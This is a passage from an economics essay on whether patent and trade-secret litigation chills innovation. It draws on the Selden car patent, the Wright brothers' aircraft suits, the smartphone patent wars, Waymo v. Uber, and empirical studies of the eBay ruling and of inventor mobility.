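George Selden, a lawyer from Rochester, New York, applied in 1879 for a patent on a car with an internal combustion engine. He kept amending the application until 1895, which helped him because American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant. American Heritage's *Nice Work If You Can Keep It* describes the result as a patent on the entire automobile, held by someone who had never built one.

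Selden sold the patent rights to a company that became the Electric Vehicle Company, for cash and a share of future royalties. The company sued Winton, one of the largest American car makers, and a supplier called Buffalo Gasolene Motor. According to Simanaitis Says (2012), a car history blog, both tried to have the cases dismissed, but Judge John Hazel read the patent broadly and ruled against Buffalo. Winton and several other manufacturers then made a deal, and in 1903 they formed the Association of Licensed Automobile Manufacturers, whose members paid 1.25% of the price of each car. By 1904, 30 companies were paying.

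The royalty on a $1,000 car was $12.50, which would have ruined few companies. The more serious danger was that established manufacturers could now help decide who else was allowed to make cars. Rae's *Early EV History* describes how they won control of the licences from the Electric Vehicle Company. The Henry Ford's *Selden Patent Lawsuit Collection*, a guide to the museum's records of the case, says the association was an effort to control competition.

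Henry Ford applied for a licence in 1903 but didn't get one, and he came to lead the companies that refused to recognise the patent. The association's side sued him and threatened to sue anyone who bought an unlicensed car. Ford promised to cover his customers' losses, according to Farm and Dairy, much as Uber later promised to cover Levandowski's. He lost at trial in 1909, but in 1911 an appeals court held that Selden's patent covered only cars with a particular type of engine, which neither Ford nor most other manufacturers used. The decision freed car makers from the fees, according to The Henry Ford's *What is the Selden Patent on Gasoline Automobiles?*

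Most members of the association had therefore spent up to eight years paying for permission they didn't need. The model of litigation costs predicts this kind of mistake, since paying 1.25% was much cheaper than finding out what the patent covered. The payments cost lawful businesses money, but they kept making cars.

There is little sign that the patent reduced entry. The number of American car makers rose through most of these years and peaked at more than 250 in 1909, by the economist Steven Klepper's count. Ford lost at trial that year, so the ruling may have discouraged some newcomers. But the number kept falling after 1911, when the patent was no longer a threat, because large manufacturers were driving out small ones. Ford's company grew enormously during the suit. It showed a $500 car in New York in 1905, when most cars cost at least twice as much, and launched the Model T before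 the trial ended.

These figures can't show how many more companies would have entered without the patent, or whether investors turned some away. Langlois thinks it is hard to say whether the patent slowed innovation, but even harder to argue that it helped. Farm and Dairy argues that it did help, because manufacturers made faster progress by trying to avoid infringement. It gives no example, and a patent that supposedly covered every petrol car would have left little room to design around it. The patent also didn't save its owner, the Electric Vehicle Company, from bankruptcy.

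### Aircraft

The Wright brothers' patent, granted in 1906, covered a way of balancing an aircraft by twisting its wings and turning its rudder. Their main American rival, Glenn Curtiss, used hinged flaps instead of twisting the wings, but the Wrights considered this the same invention. ABA Journal's *Wright Brothers Awarded Patent on Flying Machine* reports that they sued his company in August 1909 and won an injunction in January 1910. This case also went before Judge John Hazel, and the injunction lasted only a few months.

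In 1913 Hazel ruled for the Wrights and gave their patent "pioneer" status, which courts reserved for groundbreaking inventions. That status broadened what the owner could exclude. Haber and Lamoreaux explain that a machine could infringe even if it didn't match the patent's wording, as long as it did substantially the same thing in substantially the same way with the same result. Under that test, flaps were too similar to avoid infringement.

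By 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, its aircraft industry was far behind Europe's. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), calls this "beyond doubt". A common explanation is that the Wrights and Curtiss spent so much time on their legal battle that they neglected manufacturing. In the usual account, their patents also blocked everyone else until 1917, when the government pushed the industry into a patent pool, in which manufacturers licensed their patents to one another on standard terms. Time calls the Wrights pioneers of patent trolling, although they built and sold aircraft.

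Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that the patents didn't block anybody and that government officials invented the story that they did. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2014), they write that the Wrights licensed their patent early and energetically, and that after winning in court they never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. Curtiss went on to build the leading American aviation business. The 1910 injunction came before the Wrights' court victory, so it doesn't contradict this account, though it must have alarmed Curtiss.

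Katznelson and Howells's production figures also weigh against the usual account. They found that production, patenting and investment were all rising in the years before 1917, according to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, a page on a website about the Wrights. The market had not reacted badly to Hazel's 1913 ruling. But companies were expecting military orders, so the industry may have grown because of the war and still been smaller than it would have been without the patent.

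Government demand probably explains more of the gap with Europe than the lawsuits do. Governments bought most aircraft, and before 1917 the American government bought far fewer than the European powers, which had been arming for years and then fighting. The Wrights also sued competitors in Europe, so if lawsuits alone could cripple an aircraft industry, they should have hurt Europe's too. The comparison is imperfect because the Wrights did better in some countries' courts than in others.

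The pool doesn't settle the question either. American aircraft production rose steeply after it began, as the usual account would predict, but the pool began within months of the government's orders for thousands of aircraft for the war, so their effects are very hard to separate.

*Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes one of the main claims in Katznelson and Howells' revised history. It appeared on Patent Progress, a blog that campaigns for patent reform and has an interest in the older account, just as defenders of strong patents have an interest in the revised one.

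Katznelson and Howells seem right that the patent did not stop established companies from building aircraft. It is less clear how many people decided not to start an aircraft company because of it. The dispute may also have held back the Wrights, who spent years in court when they could have been improving their aircraft. Boldrin and Levine make the same complaint about Watt. If they are right, lawsuits can also prevent research by the plaintiff.

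### Smartphones

From about 2010, Apple, Samsung, Motorola, Microsoft, HTC and others sued one another over smartphones in several countries. Most of them had large defensive patent portfolios, but these did not prevent the suits. Digitopoly's *Smart phone patents and platform wars* (2011), written as the suits were multiplying, says that no other contest between technology platforms comes to mind with as many disputes over intellectual property. The best-known case, between Apple and Samsung, began in 2011. A jury awarded Apple more than $1 billion in 2012, but appeals and retrials continued until the companies settled in 2018.

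Many people thought the patent system had broken down. Landslide's *Smartphone Patent Litigation and Standard Essential Patents* (2016) quotes Richard Posner, a judge who heard a case between Apple and Motorola in 2012, as saying there was "a real chaos". Yang (2014), in *The Use and Abuse of Patents in the Smartphone Wars*, blamed patents that the government granted too easily and on too many subjects.

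The smartphone patent suits were few by some historical standards. An article republished by Innovation Alliance, a group that lobbies for strong patents, estimates that companies filed about 100 in 2011, while Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company alone filed 587 patent suits over a couple of decades. That comparison is a little misleading, because Bell's company averaged only about 30 a year. Haber and Lamoreaux make a better one, using the historian Christopher Beauchamp's data to show that American patent suits were far more common between the 1840s and 1880s than they are today, even relative to the number of patents or the size of the economy. Innovation was also rapid in those decades, so a lot of litigation doesn't necessarily stop an industry from advancing, though it might have advanced faster with fewer suits.

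The New York Times reported in 2012 that the smartphone industry had spent as much as $20 billion in two years on patent lawsuits and patent purchases. Much of that money moved from one technology company to another, so the total overstates what the industry lost. Royalties are easier to measure. Haber and Lamoreaux cite a study that put them at 3.4% of the value of all smartphones shipped in 2016, or at most 5.6% with a generous allowance for missing data. At an average price of $281, that is roughly $10 to $16 a phone. A single patent owner with monopoly power would have charged about two-thirds of the phone's value, according to the same researchers. Their programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution received gifts from Qualcomm and InterDigital, which earn royalties on phone patents, but the low royalty figure is consistent with how cheap smartphones became.

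At least one lawsuit kept a lawful product off the market for a while, an effect that prices don't show. In June 2012, a federal judge in California barred Samsung from selling its Galaxy Tab 10.1 tablet in the United States because it seemed likely to infringe an Apple design patent. A jury found in August that it did not, and the judge lifted the ban in October. The ban lasted about three months, in an industry where a new model may replace a tablet within a year. But Samsung had other tablets to sell and could wait out the ban.

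New companies kept entering the smartphone market. Xiaomi, founded in 2010, was among the world's largest smartphone makers within five years, and several other Chinese manufacturers had similar growth. Xiaomi did not sell its phones in the United States, and industry analysts often gave its small patent portfolio as one reason. If they were right, the suits limited where a newcomer sold phones but did not stop it from making them. Companies that shrank in these years, such as BlackBerry, did so mostly because they lost customers to better phones.

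Economists and lawyers also disagreed over whether the patents should exist. Graham and Vishnubhakat, who both worked at the US patent office, defended its record on software in *Of Smart Phone Wars and Software Patents* (2013). A published reply, *Ill-Conceived, Even If Competently Administered*, argued that software patents could be bad policy even if examiners applied the law correctly. Any harm from valid patents would be an effect of the patents themselves, not a chilling effect.

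### How self-driving cars compare

Like these earlier technologies, self-driving cars were changing quickly when the lawsuits began, and a few leading companies were competing to dominate the field. But nobody had a patent that was said to cover every self-driving car.

| Technology | What the disputed rights covered | How rivals could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | The separate condenser, perhaps more | Pay royalties, build the older engine or wait until 1800 |
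| Car | Supposedly every petrol car | Join the association or fight |
| Aircraft | A basic method of control | Take a licence or, from 1917, join the pool |
| Smartphone | Many separate features | License, redesign or fight |
| Self-driving car (*Waymo v. Uber*) | Parts of a lidar and 121 alleged secrets | Redesign, license or fight |

Waymo's patents were more like smartphone patents than like Selden's, since a rival could avoid them by changing a component, as Uber did in a few months. Watt's condenser was so useful that an engine builder in Cornwall could hardly compete without it.

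It has also become easier to defeat a bad patent. Ford spent years in litigation before defeating Selden's patent, 16 years after it was granted. Eric Swildens paid a $6,000 fee and, about a year later, had persuaded examiners to reject most of Waymo's 936 patent. The recent restrictions on patent challenges could make the older history more relevant again, particularly for startups that can't afford a trial.

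Trade secrets are the biggest difference between the earlier disputes and those over self-driving cars. The earlier disputes were mainly about inventions that rivals could study by reading a patent or examining a product. A manufacturer worried about Selden's patent could read it, ask a lawyer what it covered and find out the price of a licence. A startup that hires an engineer from Waymo can't look up what Waymo considers secret or ask the price of a licence to something it has never seen. It also can't count on the secret expiring, as Woolf's customers could with his patent.

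Trade secret suits also affect whether engineers change jobs and whether companies hire them. Patent owners, by contrast, threatened companies over what they made, so historians can look for missing engines, cars or manufacturers. The only sign that people feared a trade secret suit may be that an engineer stayed in her job or a startup turned her down, and even a complete count of car makers in 1909 would not show that.

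Cornwall offers the best historical evidence on secrecy itself, because its engines improved so much once engineers began to share their results. But investors there often owned shares in several mines, so they gained when a neighbour's engine improved. Companies developing self-driving cars compete for the same customers, so they would have much less reason to publish what they know, even if nobody could sue over a trade secret. Without those lawsuits, they might guard their knowledge more closely, since they could no longer rely on a court to stop a former employee from using it.

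## Does the threat of patent suits reduce research by companies?

It is hard to say how much faster steam engines or cars would have developed without patent suits, because every engine builder and car maker faced the same patents. Economists have better evidence from recent decades, when some companies became less vulnerable to patent suits than others for reasons outside their control. A 2006 Supreme Court ruling made losing a suit less dangerous, and the main patent appeals court assigns judges at random, so which patents survive depends partly on luck. Studies of the ruling and of the random assignments suggest that patents and patent suits hold back some research, though not in every industry.

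### The eBay ruling

For almost a century, American courts granted injunctions nearly automatically to patent owners who proved infringement. *Patent Policy and American Innovation After eBay* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2018) illustrates the danger with the BlackBerry. In 2001, NTP, a company that owned wireless email patents but sold no products, sued the BlackBerry's maker, Research in Motion. The patents covered a small part of the technology, but an injunction would have threatened the whole system. Research in Motion settled for $612.5 million, almost half its annual revenue. The patent office later found several of NTP's claims invalid.

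The case that changed the rule began the same year, when MercExchange sued eBay over patents that included one on its "Buy It Now" feature. A trial court awarded about $30 million but refused an injunction. The appeals court disagreed, saying that courts should grant one unless the circumstances were exceptional. In May 2006 the Supreme Court rejected both courts' reasoning. It held that a judge must decide case by case, and that an owner who wants a permanent injunction must show that:

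- the infringement has caused it irreparable harm;
- money would not be adequate compensation;
- an injunction is justified, given the hardship to each side;
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Before the ruling, nearly all patent owners who won their suits and asked for a permanent injunction got one. Afterwards about 75% did, though the rate varied widely by type of case. Mezzanotti and Simcoe cite these figures from the legal scholar Christopher Seaman, who studied 218 decisions made after the ruling.

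| Type of case | Requests for a permanent injunction that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Owner and infringer compete | 86% |
| Owner and infringer do not compete | 21% |
| Owner's business is enforcing patents | 16% |
| Pharmaceutical or biotechnology patent | 93% |
| Software patent | 53% |

Patent owners also became less likely to ask for injunctions. Acri's *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases* examined cases filed between 2000 and 2023 and found that both requests and grants fell significantly. A very large verdict no longer guarantees an injunction. Law360's *Federal Circuit Told Injunction Against Samsung Is Warranted* describes an appeal by Collision Communications, which won $445 million from Samsung but could not get the judge to stop Samsung from selling the infringing products.

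In the earlier model, the ruling reduced L, the cost of losing, but not by much for a startup whose dominant rival sues it.

### Research spending after the ruling

In theory, the ruling could have increased research or reduced it. Companies that feared being sued had less to lose, but patent owners also had less power to stop imitators. *Roadblock to Innovation* (Mezzanotti, 2021) tests which effect was larger.

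The ruling applied to every company with American business, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Mezzanotti instead compared companies that had a lot to gain from the ruling with companies that had little. He measured how much patent litigation took place in each of the patent office's 400 or so technology classes, and calculated each company's exposure from the classes in which it held patents. For example, if one class accounts for 2% of all litigated patents and another for 0.2%, a company with half its patents in each has an exposure of 1.1%. The measure doesn't depend on whether the company has sued or been sued, which might reflect its own choices.

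The comparison uses difference-in-differences, a method that estimates an event's effect by comparing how affected and unaffected groups change after it. If patent applications rose by 10% at highly exposed companies and by 7% at others, the estimated effect of the ruling would be an increase of 3 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ruling.

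The figures here are from Mezzanotti's 2017 draft and cover the two years before and after the ruling. The published version reaches the same overall conclusion. He compared companies one standard deviation apart in exposure, which is roughly the typical gap between a company and the average. Among more than 16,000 companies, the more exposed ones increased their patent applications by 3% more, or almost one extra patent each. Among about 1,000 listed companies, the more exposed ones increased research and development (R&D) spending as a share of assets by 8% more. The average listed company in the sample spent about 3% of its assets on R&D each quarter, so an 8% increase would take it to about 3.2%.

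R&D spending rose along with patenting. This matters because more patents don't always mean more research, as the chip industry's portfolio race showed. The more exposed companies also filed a smaller share of patents that looked defensive (broad patents that few others cited). The average quality of their patents, measured by citations, did not fall, and the companies became more likely to produce one of the most cited patents in its class.

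The timing is also consistent with an effect of the ruling. Companies more and less exposed to patent suits had followed similar trends before May 2006, and Mezzanotti found no comparable effect when he repeated the test with made-up ruling dates in earlier years. The results held when he compared companies only with others in the same broad industry.

The extra R&D came from companies that probably found it hard to raise money, such as smaller ones and those without a credit rating. A large loss would hurt these companies most. Companies that had been plaintiffs more often than defendants neither increased their R&D nor noticeably reduced it.

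The study measures a difference between two groups of companies, so it can't show how much total research rose. The Supreme Court also made it easier to invalidate obvious patents in April 2007, which may have helped the same companies. The 8% is not an estimate of the chilling effect, because some of the extra research may have been lawful work that companies had been afraid to do, but some may have used other people's valid patents, which had become less dangerous to infringe.

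### Newer studies of the same ruling

Antill, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency of Patent Litigation*, repeated Mezzanotti's comparison with data from 2003 to 2020 and also found that more exposed companies increased their R&D. To test whether such research benefits other companies, they studied increases in R&D that came from tax credits and were unrelated to lawsuits. When some companies did more R&D, others working on similar technology did more too, which suggests that companies were using knowledge created by others (knowledge spillovers). The effect was clear only among companies in heavily litigated fields, so litigation may be deterring research that is particularly useful to other companies.

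Antill and colleagues also built a mathematical model of an economy in which companies invent, sue each other and settle. In the model, a reform like the eBay ruling raises social welfare by 2.98%, and doubling the cost of filing a suit raises it by 1.85%. A company can be a defendant today and a plaintiff later, so these reforms give it more freedom to launch new products but less protection for its own inventions. The estimates suggest that welfare rises because the added freedom is worth more than the lost protection. But the exact percentages depend on many assumptions about how companies behave. Patent owners in the model sue only companies that have infringed, so it provides little evidence about research that infringes nothing.

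*Growth of Firms under Injunction Risk* (Bereskin, Hsu and Wang, 2026) looked at products instead of research. It found that defendants in cases over information and communications technology launched more new products after the ruling and became more profitable. The increase in new products was larger at companies with limited access to finance, as with Mezzanotti's R&D results. The paper used new trademarks to count new products, according to its summary. Trademarks capture things that patents miss, but a company can launch a product without doing much research. It might also launch more products because it has become cheaper to use someone else's invention.

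### What happens when a court cancels a patent

The eBay ruling weakened one remedy but left patents in force. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) studied whether removing a patent entirely leads to more follow-on innovation (later inventions that build on an earlier one).

Simply comparing cancelled patents with surviving ones could mislead. A commercially promising technology is more likely to have strong patent protection, and it also attracts more follow-on research whether or not the patent survives. Galasso and Schankerman got around this problem by using the random assignment of judges at the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. A computer program picks three judges at random for each case, and some judges are much readier than others to cancel a patent. One of two equally promising patents can therefore be cancelled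 while the other survives, just because different judges heard the cases.

Later inventors must still cite a relevant patent after a court cancels it, so Galasso and Schankerman could compare citations to cancelled and upheld patents. Cancellation raised later citations by about 50% on average. The increase began only after two years. Publicity from the court case should have raised citations sooner, so the delay suggests that new research caused the increase.

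The effect varied widely around this average. For most patents, cancellation had no measurable effect. It had an effect in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (including biotechnology), but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. Galasso and Schankerman attribute this to the fact that products in the affected fields combine many inventions, whose patents have many different owners. A company may need several licences, and any of the negotiations can fail.

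The entire effect came from large companies' patents, which more small companies began to build on. When a court cancelled a small or medium-sized company's patent, citations did not rise significantly. This is some of the best evidence that dominant companies' patents keep newcomers out of a field. It is also relevant to self-driving cars, which depend heavily on computers and electronics. But a large company isn't necessarily dominant in the market where a particular patent matters, and the study doesn't show that the owners had threatened anyone.

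Much of the 50% increase seems to come from patent rights themselves and from failed licensing negotiations, rather than from a chilling effect in which companies exaggerate the threat of weak suits. The small companies had apparently been avoiding research that turned out to be lawful, since an invalid patent gives its owner no right to stop anyone. But the increase was concentrated among the strongest patents, the ones that judges were least likely to cancel. Most panels would have upheld them, so companies that stayed away were taking a realistic view of the law.

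Citations are also an imperfect measure of research. Inventors might avoid citing a large company's patent until a court has cancelled it, without changing their research, just as competitors cite patents less once a non-practising entity owns them. Galasso and Schankerman checked their results against data on new products in two fields. Cancellation led to more new products in medical instruments but not in drugs, which matched the citation results. They had no similar check for computers or electronics.

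In a second study that relied on the random choice of judges, *Patent rights, innovation, and firm exit*, Galasso and Schankerman (2018) found that owners whose patents were cancelled reduced their patenting by 50% on average over the next five years. The effect was large for small and medium-sized companies. Together, the two studies suggest that a large company's patent can hold back small rivals, while a small company's patent often supports its owner's research without blocking much of anyone else's.

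Neither study shows what would happen without patents. The patent owners did their research expecting protection, and they might have done less if they had known a court would invalidate their patents.

### Companies that were sued

A more direct test is whether companies cut R&D after being sued. In *Does Patent Litigation Reduce Corporate R&D?*, Smeets (2014) compared listed American companies that had faced infringement suits with similar companies that had not. The sued companies reduced their R&D.

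It is hard to tell whether a suit caused a company to cut R&D, because plaintiffs choose whom to sue. They may prefer a company that has just launched a successful product, and such a company might have cut its R&D anyway because the development work was finished. Comparing it with a similar company that wasn't sued helps only if the data include everything that affects both the chance of being sued and R&D spending. The company could also have cut R&D by dropping a project that really did infringe.

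Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2014) found in *Patent Trolls* that non-practising entities tend to sue companies with plenty of cash, even if the cash comes from a business unrelated to the alleged infringement. A plaintiff mainly interested in stopping infringement would have little reason to consider that unrelated cash.

Companies did less research after losing to a non-practising entity or settling with one. An early version of the study, reported in Slashdot's *How Patent Trolls Destroy Innovation*, found that they spent an average of $211 million less on R&D than companies that won. Comparing them with winners is better than comparing them with companies that nobody sued, because the plaintiffs had targeted both groups. But companies that settle may differ from those that fight and win, and only very large companies could cut R&D by so much, so the figure is weak evidence about startups.

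In Cohen and colleagues' theory, non-practising entities could help small inventors by making infringement more expensive. But *Patent Trolls* found no sign that much of the money the entities collected reached the original inventors, or that innovation increased in the industries where they were most active.

Catherine Tucker's 2014 study of medical imaging software avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies. A non-practising entity had sued several suppliers over how their software handled images. Tucker compared this software with similar products from the same suppliers that the suit didn't cover. Sales of the affected software fell by about a third, apparently because the suppliers released fewer improvements during the case. This is unusually direct evidence that a suit can delay development work, but it comes from a single dispute.

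Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker (2016) found that venture capital investment in a region of the United States first rose with the number of litigated patents and then fell once there were many, perhaps because a moderate amount of litigation is a sign that a region has valuable inventions. When they counted only suits by frequent litigators, many of which are non-practising entities, more litigation went with less investment even at low levels of litigation. This is consistent with investors avoiding companies that might be sued, but plaintiffs also tend to sue companies that have money, so it is hard to be sure which caused which.

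### Does weaker enforcement hurt small inventors?

Barnett (2020), in *The Long Shadow of the Blackberry Shutdown That Wasn’t*, argues that the eBay ruling prevented one kind of opportunism by encouraging another, in which a large company uses a smaller company's invention without permission and waits to see if the owner sues. Barnett quotes a former head of patents at Apple, who told The Economist that this "efficient infringement" could almost be viewed as a "fiduciary responsibility" for companies with enough cash.

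Under the model of litigation costs, infringing a patent can cost a large company less than licensing it. Suppose a licence would cost $20 million. If the company infringes instead, there is a 50% chance that the owner will sue. A suit would cost $4 million to defend, with a 50% chance of having to pay the $20 million as well. The expected cost of infringing is $7 million, far less than the licence. Even if a court were certain to triple the damages after a loss, the expected cost would be only $17 million. An injunction changes the calculation because the company could lose the whole product.

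Barnett's main example is Sonos, which makes wireless speakers. It sued Google in 2020, alleging that Google had copied its technology after the two companies worked together. Sonos said it had similar complaints about Amazon but couldn't afford to sue both. Barnett takes no view on whether Sonos was right, and a plaintiff's allegations don't show how often large companies behave this way. Sonos could also seek an import ban from the US International Trade Commission, which doesn't apply the eBay test. The commission ordered a ban on infringing Google devices in January 2022.

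If Barnett is right, the ruling should have made it harder for startups to raise money, since investors would value their patents less. Christian Helmers and Brian Love tested this on venture-backed startups founded between 2002 and 2005. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Helmers and Love on Injunctions and Venture Capital* (2026) reports that they found at most a modest and mixed effect. Medical technology and IT startups, which the ruling should have affected most, were no more likely than startups in other fields to shut down or to raise money at a lower valuation, and no less likely to raise another round. The same was broadly true of startups that had applied for patents before the ruling.

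These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the ruling severely harmed startups, but they don't rule out Barnett's concern. Some startups may have lost useful protection while others gained the freedom to use patented technology, leaving little change on average. The sample also omits any companies that were never founded because their patents would have been too weak.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe found no sign of harm to patenting, R&D spending, venture capital or productivity in the economy as a whole after the 2006 eBay ruling. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure the ruling's effect, because so much else changed, including a deep recession. Intel paid for the research and belonged to a group that had argued against automatic injunctions in the case.

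Critics of the eBay ruling believe that much of its damage is hidden. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that making injunctions harder to get reduces what every patent owner can charge for a licence, even when nobody infringes, but admits that this is hard to measure because most licensing is secret. C4IP, which campaigns for stronger patents, is promoting the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, a bill that would bring back a presumption in favour of injunctions. If the studies of the ruling are right, the Act would probably reduce research at companies in heavily litigated fields, though it might help some small patent owners.

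### Suits between rivals

Waymo and Uber were competitors, but many patent disputes are between companies in different businesses. In European suits filed between 2010 and 2019, only 32.8% of the pairs of plaintiffs and defendants had the same main industry, according to a study by Stefania Fusco and Valerio Sterzi described in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Fusco and Sterzi on Patent Injunctions in Europe* (2026). This figure probably understates how many suits were between competitors. The same method might put Waymo and Uber in different industries, because Waymo's parent earns most of its money from advertising and Uber from transport.

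The eBay ruling changed little for direct competitors, so Mezzanotti's results are better evidence about the threat of suits from non-practising entities and other outsiders than about the threat from a dominant rival.

A non-practising entity usually wants money, so it has little to gain from destroying a defendant's business. A competitor may gain more from delaying the defendant than from winning damages, but the risk of a counterclaim may make it slower to sue.

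In Antill and colleagues' model, making suits harder to bring has a larger effect when the plaintiff is protecting its market share than when it is seeking payment, because suits to protect market share keep more new products off the market. This result supports the view that suits by established rivals do more harm to innovation, but it comes from a simulation, and nobody has yet confirmed it by comparing real companies. Galasso and Schankerman's finding about large patent owners and small followers is the closest to a direct test.

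Europe may eventually provide more evidence. Its Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023, grants injunctions almost automatically, much as American courts did before 2006. Companies that sell in both markets now face a greater risk of having a product blocked in Europe than in the United States. Any result from Europe would concern only patents, so it could not show whether companies also avoid research or hiring for fear of a trade secret suit.

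## Do engineers move less and invent less where enforcement is tougher?

Companies sometimes sue partly to influence their own engineers. In the 1980s, Intel's chief executive reportedly ordered two intellectual property suits every quarter to discourage engineers from leaving with the company's technology (Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, 2009, *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*). If this works, engineers should be less likely to leave employers that sue often, and those who leave should take less knowledge with them. Economists have found both patterns among American chip companies. It is harder to tell whether tougher enforcement also makes engineers invent less.

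### A reputation for suing

Patents cite relevant earlier patents, and economists use these citations to trace how knowledge spreads. Suppose our lidar startup hires the laser engineer from its larger rival. If the startup's patents then cite the rival's more often than before, she has probably brought some of what she learned there with her. This can be lawful, since competitors are allowed to learn from a patent.

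Agarwal and colleagues used this method on 447 US semiconductor companies from 1973 to 2003. They identified 1,166 job moves by looking for inventors who had patented at one company and later at another. They also collected a history of patent suits for 129 of the companies. These 129 companies filed 270 suits between 1973 and 2001, and more than half of the companies filed none.

Hires from litigious companies led to fewer citations than the authors would otherwise have expected. Each suit the former employer had filed in the past five years cut the citations linked to each hire by about 5% if the new employer was an established company, and by about 10% if it was less than five years old, had fewer than 100 employees or was privately owned.

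Hiring still spread a lot of knowledge. The estimates imply that when an established company hired one inventor from a company that had filed no recent suits, it cited that company's patents about 68% more. If the former employer had filed three recent suits, the increase was about 44%. When the hiring company was young, small or private, one hire multiplied citations by nearly five if the former employer had filed no recent suits and by about 3.6 if it had filed three.

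The effect also extended to companies that the former employer had never sued. It hardly changed when Agarwal and colleagues accounted separately for pairs of companies that had faced each other in court, though it was much larger for those pairs. This fits the theory that suing one rival can deter others. But young, small and private companies got no measurable benefit from a history of suing, perhaps because the companies hiring their engineers doubted that the former employer could afford to sue again.

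Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between companies based in California and those elsewhere. They had expected a weaker effect in California, where most non-compete agreements are void and engineers change jobs often. But patent law is federal, so a California employer can sue over its patents even though it can't stop an engineer from joining a competitor.

Citations may have fallen because the new employer kept its recruit away from lawful work that resembled her old job, which would be a chilling effect. They may also have fallen because it stopped her from using technology that her former employer had patented, which is what patents are meant to do. The study can't separate these two explanations. A company worried about being sued might also leave out citations that could attract a lawsuit, but patent examiners add missing ones, and the main results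 include the citations they add.

### Who stays and who leaves

The same three economists also studied whether litigious companies keep more of their engineers. The figures here come from a draft, *More Stars Stay, but the Brightest Ones Still Leave* (Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal, 2013), and the final version appeared in 2015. It begins with a model of an engineer whose employer has patented her idea. She leaves if

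e > (a + (1 − a)g)i + gK

Here e is what the idea would be worth to her elsewhere, and i is what it is worth to her employer if no competitor uses it. If she leaves, the employer loses a share a of i. The chance that the employer sues is g, and the suit would cost it K.

Suppose the idea is worth $10 million to her employer, which would lose 30% of that if she left. An employer that never sues would pay up to $3 million to keep her, so she leaves if the idea is worth more than $3 million elsewhere. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the employer would sue, at a cost to itself of $3 million. The employer would still pay up to $3 million to keep her, but she would also face an average loss of $5 million from the possible suit, so she leaves only if the idea is worth more than $8 million elsewhere.

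In this model, many engineers whose ideas are valuable to their employer stay because of the threat of a lawsuit, but those with the best prospects elsewhere still leave.

The data on chip companies fit this prediction. Each additional patent suit a company had filed in the previous three years reduced its annual rate of inventor departures by almost 3%. Companies that sued had filed three on average, which implies a reduction of about 9%. The absolute effect was small, because Agarwal and colleagues had found that only about 1.9% of inventors in the industry moved each year. A company with 1,000 inventors would lose about 17 a year instead of 19.

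A company with a promising new technology might sue more often and also give its engineers a good reason to stay. To check whether this explained why fewer engineers left litigious companies, Ganco and colleagues used differences in how busy and experienced local courts were. These affect a company's decision to sue but shouldn't directly affect an engineer's decision to leave. Litigious companies still had fewer departures. The result also held for engineers who joined before their employer became litigious, so it wasn't just that litigious companies attracted people who rarely change jobs.

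For each additional suit, the engineers who left produced 2.1% more patents a year at their new companies, and their new patents received 3.2% more citations. But before leaving, they had been slightly less productive than engineers who left less litigious employers. This pattern may explain part of the fall in citations that Agarwal and colleagues found. If the engineers whose ideas are most valuable to their employer stay, those who leave will have less reason to build on its patents.

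Tougher enforcement of non-compete agreements seems to matter more than an extra patent suit. Ganco and colleagues used an index that scores states from 0 to 9 on how readily they enforce these agreements. A one-point increase went with an 11.3% fall in departures, roughly the same fall as with four more patent suits. But the index changed over time in only three states, so this estimate is less certain.

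A patent may keep an engineer in her job even if nobody sues over it. In *The Effect of Patent Protection on Inventor Mobility*, Melero, Palomeras and Wehrheim (2017) studied 69,136 inventors who first applied for a patent between 2001 and 2012. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so an inventor can get an extra patent through luck. One additional patent reduced an inventor's chance of changing employers by about 25%.

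The reduction was 42% in fields like chemicals and pharmaceuticals, but much smaller in fields like electronics, where a single patent usually covers only a small part of a product. Melero and colleagues suggest that a patent makes an inventor less useful to rivals, who can't use her invention, and more useful to her employer, which needs her help to develop the invention. An engineer who stays because her employer values her more hasn't been deterred from leaving.

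### States that accepted inevitable disclosure

Trade secret law can restrict job moves more directly, because courts in some states will bar a move under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. States accepted the doctrine at different times, so economists can compare inventors affected by a change with inventors elsewhere.

Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) used data on 353,889 inventors from 1976 to 2003 in *Trade secrets and innovation*. They counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Two to four years after a state accepted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, this weighted count was 4–6% lower per inventor than it would otherwise have been. By the fifth year, the fall was no longer statistically significant. Rulings against the doctrine, which mostly left the law unchanged, had no significant effect on individual inventors.

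The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because only five states accepted the doctrine during the period and the two-year estimate depends on the 23,527 inventors who experienced a change. But a simpler comparison between Illinois, where the PepsiCo ruling came in 1995, and seven other Midwestern states also showed a fall, of about 7%.

Contigiani and colleagues also estimated that a whole state's total fell by about 25 percentage points. This figure deserves little weight, because the estimated fall was just as large in states that had rejected the doctrine.

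Patents can fall without any fall in invention if companies keep more of their inventions secret. Suppose a company makes ten inventions a year, patents eight and keeps two secret. If the law then gives secrets better protection, the company may patent six and keep four secret. Its patents fall by 25%, but it still makes ten inventions. This is the main difficulty in measuring the effects of trade secret law. Contigiani and colleagues tested this explanation and two others.

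Citations per patent fell by about 5% in discrete technologies, such as chemicals, and hardly changed in complex ones, such as electronics and vehicles. If a switch from patents to secrecy were the whole explanation, the fall should have been concentrated in complex technologies, where companies can switch most easily. A complex product contains many inventions, so its maker can keep some secret and still patent the rest. The maker of a discrete product may have only one important invention and be reluctant to give up its patent.

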